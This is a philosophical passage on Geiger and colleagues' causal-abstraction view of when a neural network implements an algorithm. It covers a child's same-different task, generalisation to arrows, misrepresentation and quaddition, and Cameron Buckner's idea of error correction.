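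Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a complicated translation, because a researcher can still use the translation to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm gives a good explanation. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and we say that she compares the relations within the pairs. We should then expect her to succeed with up and down arrows too, if she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but fails the task, her inner state represented sameness within a limited range at best. A translation fitted only to shapes and faces may predict nothing about how she does with arrows.

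They conclude that understanding a system's representations purely through their causal role isn't enough to predict what the system will do in new situations or after more learning. This is a problem for the strong reading of the forum comment if "role" means any pattern of causes and effects that some translation can reveal. A defender can answer that what the child would do with arrows is also part of her algorithm, and so part of the role. The defender then needs a principled way to determine which description of the algorithm is right.

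The same choice arises when a network makes a mistake. Suppose a network follows the same-or-different algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as a match. Another algorithm, with this exception built in, fits the network perfectly, just as quaddition fits all the shopkeeper's past sums. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this algorithm may be simpler and more useful for prediction. They also mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner's idea that the larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, and so move towards the simpler algorithm.

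Buckner's idea is close to the forum comment's appeal to improvements that the agent could recognise. If further training removed the exception, that would show what the training rewards. Whether this was also the network's own standard would depend on whether anything in the network could detect the mistake.
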